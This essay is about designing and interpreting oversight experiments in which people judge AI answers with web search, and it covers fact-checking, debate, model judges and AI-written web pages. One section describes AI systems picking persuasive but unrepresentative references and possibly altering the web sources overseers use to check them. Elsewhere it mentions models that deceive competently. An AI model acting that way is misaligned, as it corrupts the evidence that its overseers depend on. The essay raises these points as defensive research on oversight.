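When the web has the whole answer, a rater's job is to look it up. A rater who finds the date of a treaty on a government website has done what her employer wanted, so the lookup doesn't contaminate her score. An open-web experiment on factual questions is a good model of her work.

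This is also the work that an AI with a search engine can most easily take over, as the fact-checking model built by Jain and colleagues shows. People may then see only the claims the AI is unsure about. Those are harder than average, so an experiment on a random sample of claims would overstate how well people will do on them.

When a reviewer can check only parts of an AI's work on the web, she has to combine what she finds. Suppose an AI agent has rewritten the code that calculates a company's invoices. The reviewer can look up how a library rounds numbers in its public documentation, and she can search a vulnerability database for known flaws in the version the code uses. But she can't look up whether the new code charges the right customers. She can run tests, which are often more useful than any search, but she has to decide what to test.

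She also has to know what the user wanted. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* addresses this with a system that breaks a request for a website into small decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options, or to answer "don't know" or "don't care". With GPT-5 writing the specification, the document met 67% of the user's requirements, compared with 48% for a coding tool that worked without such questions. The users were simulated and there were only 37 test cases. Search could hardly have confounded the comparison, though, because what a particular user wants is not on the web.

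A single job can contain all three kinds of work, so it is better to sort individual decisions than job titles. The code reviewer, for example, may also have to find out whether a library's licence allows commercial use, which they can do by reading the licence.

### A result with no published answer

The clearest recent case of the third kind is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, without an accompanying paper.

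A judge who searched the web for the answer that day would have found 167 years of failed attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong, so a judge who relied on that record would have rejected a correct proof.

Computer checking settled the matter within a day, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes. Experts had already vetted a statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same proof file. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

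*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and a second, independently written checker checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems and found no errors.

Human judgment mattered most at the first step, where people had to decide whether a short formal statement matched what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. After that, nobody had to follow the argument to know it was correct. Rubinstein's checks finished on 21 November. The draft of a readable guide, dated 22 November, was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove.

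The web was useful even here, since people downloaded the proof, the library and the checkers from it. A search ban would also have blocked these downloads, which let people test the answer but did not give it to them.

Rubinstein ran the Waterloo check with Claude Code, which is built on the same family of models that helped find the proof. This overlap isn't worrying, because the verdict came from ordinary checking programs and didn't depend on Claude's opinion. Rubinstein also published the scripts, and other people ran their own checks. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran theirs on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have affected them.

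Computer programs can certify few scientific results. If an AI system proposes a drug that should shrink a certain tumour, someone has to run a trial to test the claim, and before that someone has to decide whether the argument for the drug is good enough to justify one. Experiments on how well people evaluate arguments matter most for decisions like that, and least for proofs that a computer can check.

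### Time and cost per verdict

In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, each question took 20 minutes and cost $17.50 in pay. At those rates, 10,000 verdicts would take 3,300 hours and cost $175,000. That is far too expensive for most of the ratings used to train a chatbot, though it is cheap for a decision about a drug trial.

Raters in the fact-checking study worked much faster, at about 25 sentences an hour in the first wave, or 2.4 minutes each. The sentences they checked were simpler than questions about surgery, so the difference in speed doesn't show how much care either group took. Still, "people with web access" can describe quite different kinds of work. In two minutes, a rater can read the top of a search page but probably can't compare sources or follow up a doubtful premise.

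The same pool of raters later slowed to 13 sentences an hour, and their unassisted accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Practice and the loss of weaker raters may explain much of the improvement, so the extra time may not have caused it. An organisation whose raters work daily should still be wary of relying on results from people who did the task only once.

Allowing more time also doesn't guarantee that people will use it. Recchia and colleagues told their second wave of judges that they could take more than 20 minutes, but few did, despite the bonus for correct answers.

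### More capable models

As models improve and make fewer errors, the value of a judge's work changes even if her skill stays the same. Suppose she catches 60% of a model's errors and wrongly rejects 10% of its correct answers.

| Out of 1,000 answers | Model wrong 25% of the time | Model wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors she catches | 150 | 12 |
| Correct answers she rejects | 75 | 98 |
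| Share of her rejections that are justified | 67% | 11% |

With the better model, nine out of ten of her objections are mistaken. Her colleagues may start to ignore her, or she may stop objecting. An experiment in which the model is wrong on a quarter or half of the questions can't show how she would respond to that.

The remaining errors will also be different. Recchia and colleagues warn that drawing out contradictions, which worked for many judges in their first study, would probably fail against a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent, or one that deceives competently. Web search might then matter more, because an outside source can expose a consistent error, but only if the source is right and independent of the model.

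### Searching through AI

Many overseers will search the web with AI tools, even if nobody planned for it. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) reports that parents and schools can't turn off Google's AI answers. In the tests it describes, those answers presented right and wrong information with similar confidence and treated forum posts as comparable to medical institutions. An overseer therefore can't judge such an answer by how confident it sounds, or assume that it gives more weight to reliable sources.

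The answers are becoming more accurate and harder to check. In the audit that Webb describes, the company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews twice. They were wrong 15% of the time in October 2025, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), and about 9% of the time in February 2026, after Google moved to a newer model. The Decoder reports that over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

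Together, these figures imply that the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%. Although someone who copies the overview is now better off, anyone who opens the links to check it is worse off and may reject a correct answer because its sources don't support it.

An experimenter who hides AI overviews from her judges is therefore studying conditions that few workplaces have.

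### Machine-written sources

AI-generated text is also spreading on ordinary pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of the pages they could sample in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. Pew Research Center's *how much of the internet is written with ai* puts the figure at 9% in June 2026. Pew counted English pages that a single detector flagged as showing significant signs of AI authorship, while Visokay and colleagues covered all languages, used two detectors and corrected for the detectors' errors. The higher estimate is probably closer to the share of pages with any AI-written or AI-edited text, but no detector is reliable enough to settle the matter.

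Where people look also matters more than the average. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 11.6% on the web's most heavily linked sites, such as those of Wikimedia and the European Union, and at 27.5% on the least linked, which include small businesses and personal sites. Government and university pages had less AI text than commercial ones.

Search engines don't reliably keep such pages from readers. He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, looked for sites whose prose is mostly machine-written. They ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025, and about two-thirds returned at least one such site in the top 20 results. Of the linked sites they could classify, 13.6% were mostly machine-written. Both figures are lower bounds, because the free detectors they used miss text from the newest models.

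None of these studies measured whether the pages were accurate, and a machine-written page can be perfectly correct. The larger problem for oversight is that it may not be independent. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time on two-option questions, and a judge checks its answer on a page that is right 80% of the time. If the page's errors are unrelated to the model's and it agrees with the model, the chance that the model is right rises to

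0.75 × 0.8 / (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 0.92

If the page repeats what a similar model wrote, it would agree whether or not the answer is right, so the answer's chance of being right stays at 0.75. If 30% of pages are repeats and the judge can't tell which, agreement raises that chance to about 0.85. Finding three more pages that agree adds little if they all come from the same source.

Judges in laboratory studies have mostly faced a milder version of this problem, because many of the pages they read were older than the model they were judging. Results from 2023 may therefore overstate how much search can help an overseer now.

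### Sources that the judged system can influence

A system can affect the evidence people use to judge it without intending to deceive them. Nakano and colleagues noticed that their training procedure rewarded the model for choosing references that raters would find convincing, even if those references did not fairly reflect the evidence. They thought the problem would grow with more capable models and more subjective questions. They suggested addressing it through debate, with models searching for evidence on both sides.

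They also considered a more serious risk, that a model able to change web pages might alter the sources people use to check it. They judged this risk very low for their own system, which could only send searches and follow existing links, but many current agents can do much more.

The general precaution is to give overseers some evidence which the system could neither write nor select, such as a saved copy of a reference work, a measurement someone else made, or a test run on a separate machine. The oversight experiments with human judges described here don't include a system that tries to influence its judges' sources, so their accuracy figures don't measure how people would cope with one.

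### Model judges with search tools

Researchers increasingly use AI models as judges because people are slow and expensive. A model with a search tool is a stand-in for a person with a browser only when researchers want to predict what people will do. If an organisation plans to use models as overseers, the model judge's own accuracy is what matters.

Model judges can be very good at checking facts when they serve as overseers themselves. The fact-checking model of Jain and colleagues beat even a majority vote of unassisted people, who scored 80.6%, though not on the sentences where it was least confident. A researcher who had used the model as a stand-in for people would have underestimated people's accuracy on those sentences, where their help was most valuable.

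Adding search doesn't always help a model judge either. Recchia and colleagues built a pipeline in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke an answer into separate facts, checked each one against search results and then gave a verdict. It was no more accurate than asking a model the question directly. They also trained GPT-4o on 72 records of how their two best human researchers had worked, with no improvement. Both models are now old, so newer ones may well do better, but the human judges also gained little from checking claims one by one.

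Testing a protocol with stand-ins for human judges can also give the wrong answer about whether it works. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate helped people but not the weaker AI models, so anyone who had tested only those models would have concluded that debate doesn't work on those questions.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* offers a more encouraging comparison. Model judges and human judges both preferred the websites built with its method. They disagreed about the level, however. For the websites built without the method, the model judge found that 34% of requirements were met, and the human judges 45%. (The people scored only the sites that ran successfully, which may explain the gap.)

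Models and people differ in ways that matter for search. A model may remember an exam question from its training and not need to look it up, and it doesn't get bored reading search results. Recchia and colleagues warn that models may also have confirmation bias, but we can't assume that the bias is as strong in models as in people or that it affects the same questions.

Model judges can still replace human judges for some purposes. If a model judge finds a page with the answer, the question is searchable, whether or not people would have found the page. Researchers can also try twenty versions of a protocol on models and test the best two on people. Before using model judges to predict the size of an effect on people, they should run both kinds of judge on the same few hundred questions, with and without the protocol. The protocol's gain has to match between the two kinds of judge, both on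 questions the model under test gets right and on questions it gets wrong. Matching overall accuracy isn't enough, because two kinds of judge can be equally accurate overall and respond to debate in opposite ways.

### Making a transfer claim

A transfer claim is a claim that a result from an experiment will hold in a particular use. It needs evidence from that use as well as from the experiment.

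1. Draw a random sample of the decisions that overseers really make, perhaps 200 of them. Ask separate searchers to look for each answer, with the tools and time that the overseers have. The result is the share of decisions with a findable answer.

2. Sort the experiment's questions in the same way, again with separate searchers. Sorting them by what the judges themselves found would be a mistake, because a debate can change which answers they find.

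3. Give the judges the overseers' tools, including any AI summaries on the search page, and about as much time per verdict. Recruit people with similar practice if possible.

4. Estimate how often the deployed model is wrong. If errors are rare, include more of them in the experiment than the overseers will meet, but then check in a smaller group whether judges behave differently when errors are rare.

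5. Report accuracy separately for questions with and without a findable answer, and within each of these for questions the model got right and wrong. Then weight the results by how common each kind is in the intended use.

Splitting the results by whether judges can find the answer through web search matters because the share of questions with findable answers can differ between the experiment and the intended use. Suppose that share is 60% in the experiment but only 10% in the intended use.

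| | Findable answer | No findable answer | Total in the experiment | Predicted total in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 90% | 62% | 78.8% | 64.8% |
| Search and debate | 91% | 70% | 82.6% | 72.1% |
| Gain from debate | 1 point | 8 points | 3.8 points | 7.3 points |

The experiment's total overstates how accurate the overseers will be by more than 10 points and understates the benefit of debate by almost half. Someone who knew only the two totals might reject a worthwhile protocol.

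Visokay and colleagues use the same kind of weighting to generalize from their sample to the whole web. They estimate the share of AI text for each combination of language, text length, type of domain and position in the web's network, then weight each estimate by the number of such pages. Weighting can correct only for differences the researcher has measured. If exam questions without a findable answer are easier to argue about than real research problems, the 70% in the table will be too high for research problems, and weighting will not reveal the error.

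Splitting the results by whether judges could look up the answer also takes many questions. Recchia and colleagues had 12 questions on which the model was wrong. If judges could look up the answers to half of those, each estimate of how well they catch errors would rest on six questions, however many people answered them. An experimenter who plans to claim that the results transfer to deployment needs dozens of questions in each group.

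The claim should name the conditions, as in "Raters with five minutes and Google's AI summaries catch about half of this model's errors on claims whose answer they can't find, and reject 8% of its correct answers." Once the system is in use, the organisation can test that prediction by occasionally mixing answers it knows to be right or wrong into the raters' ordinary work.
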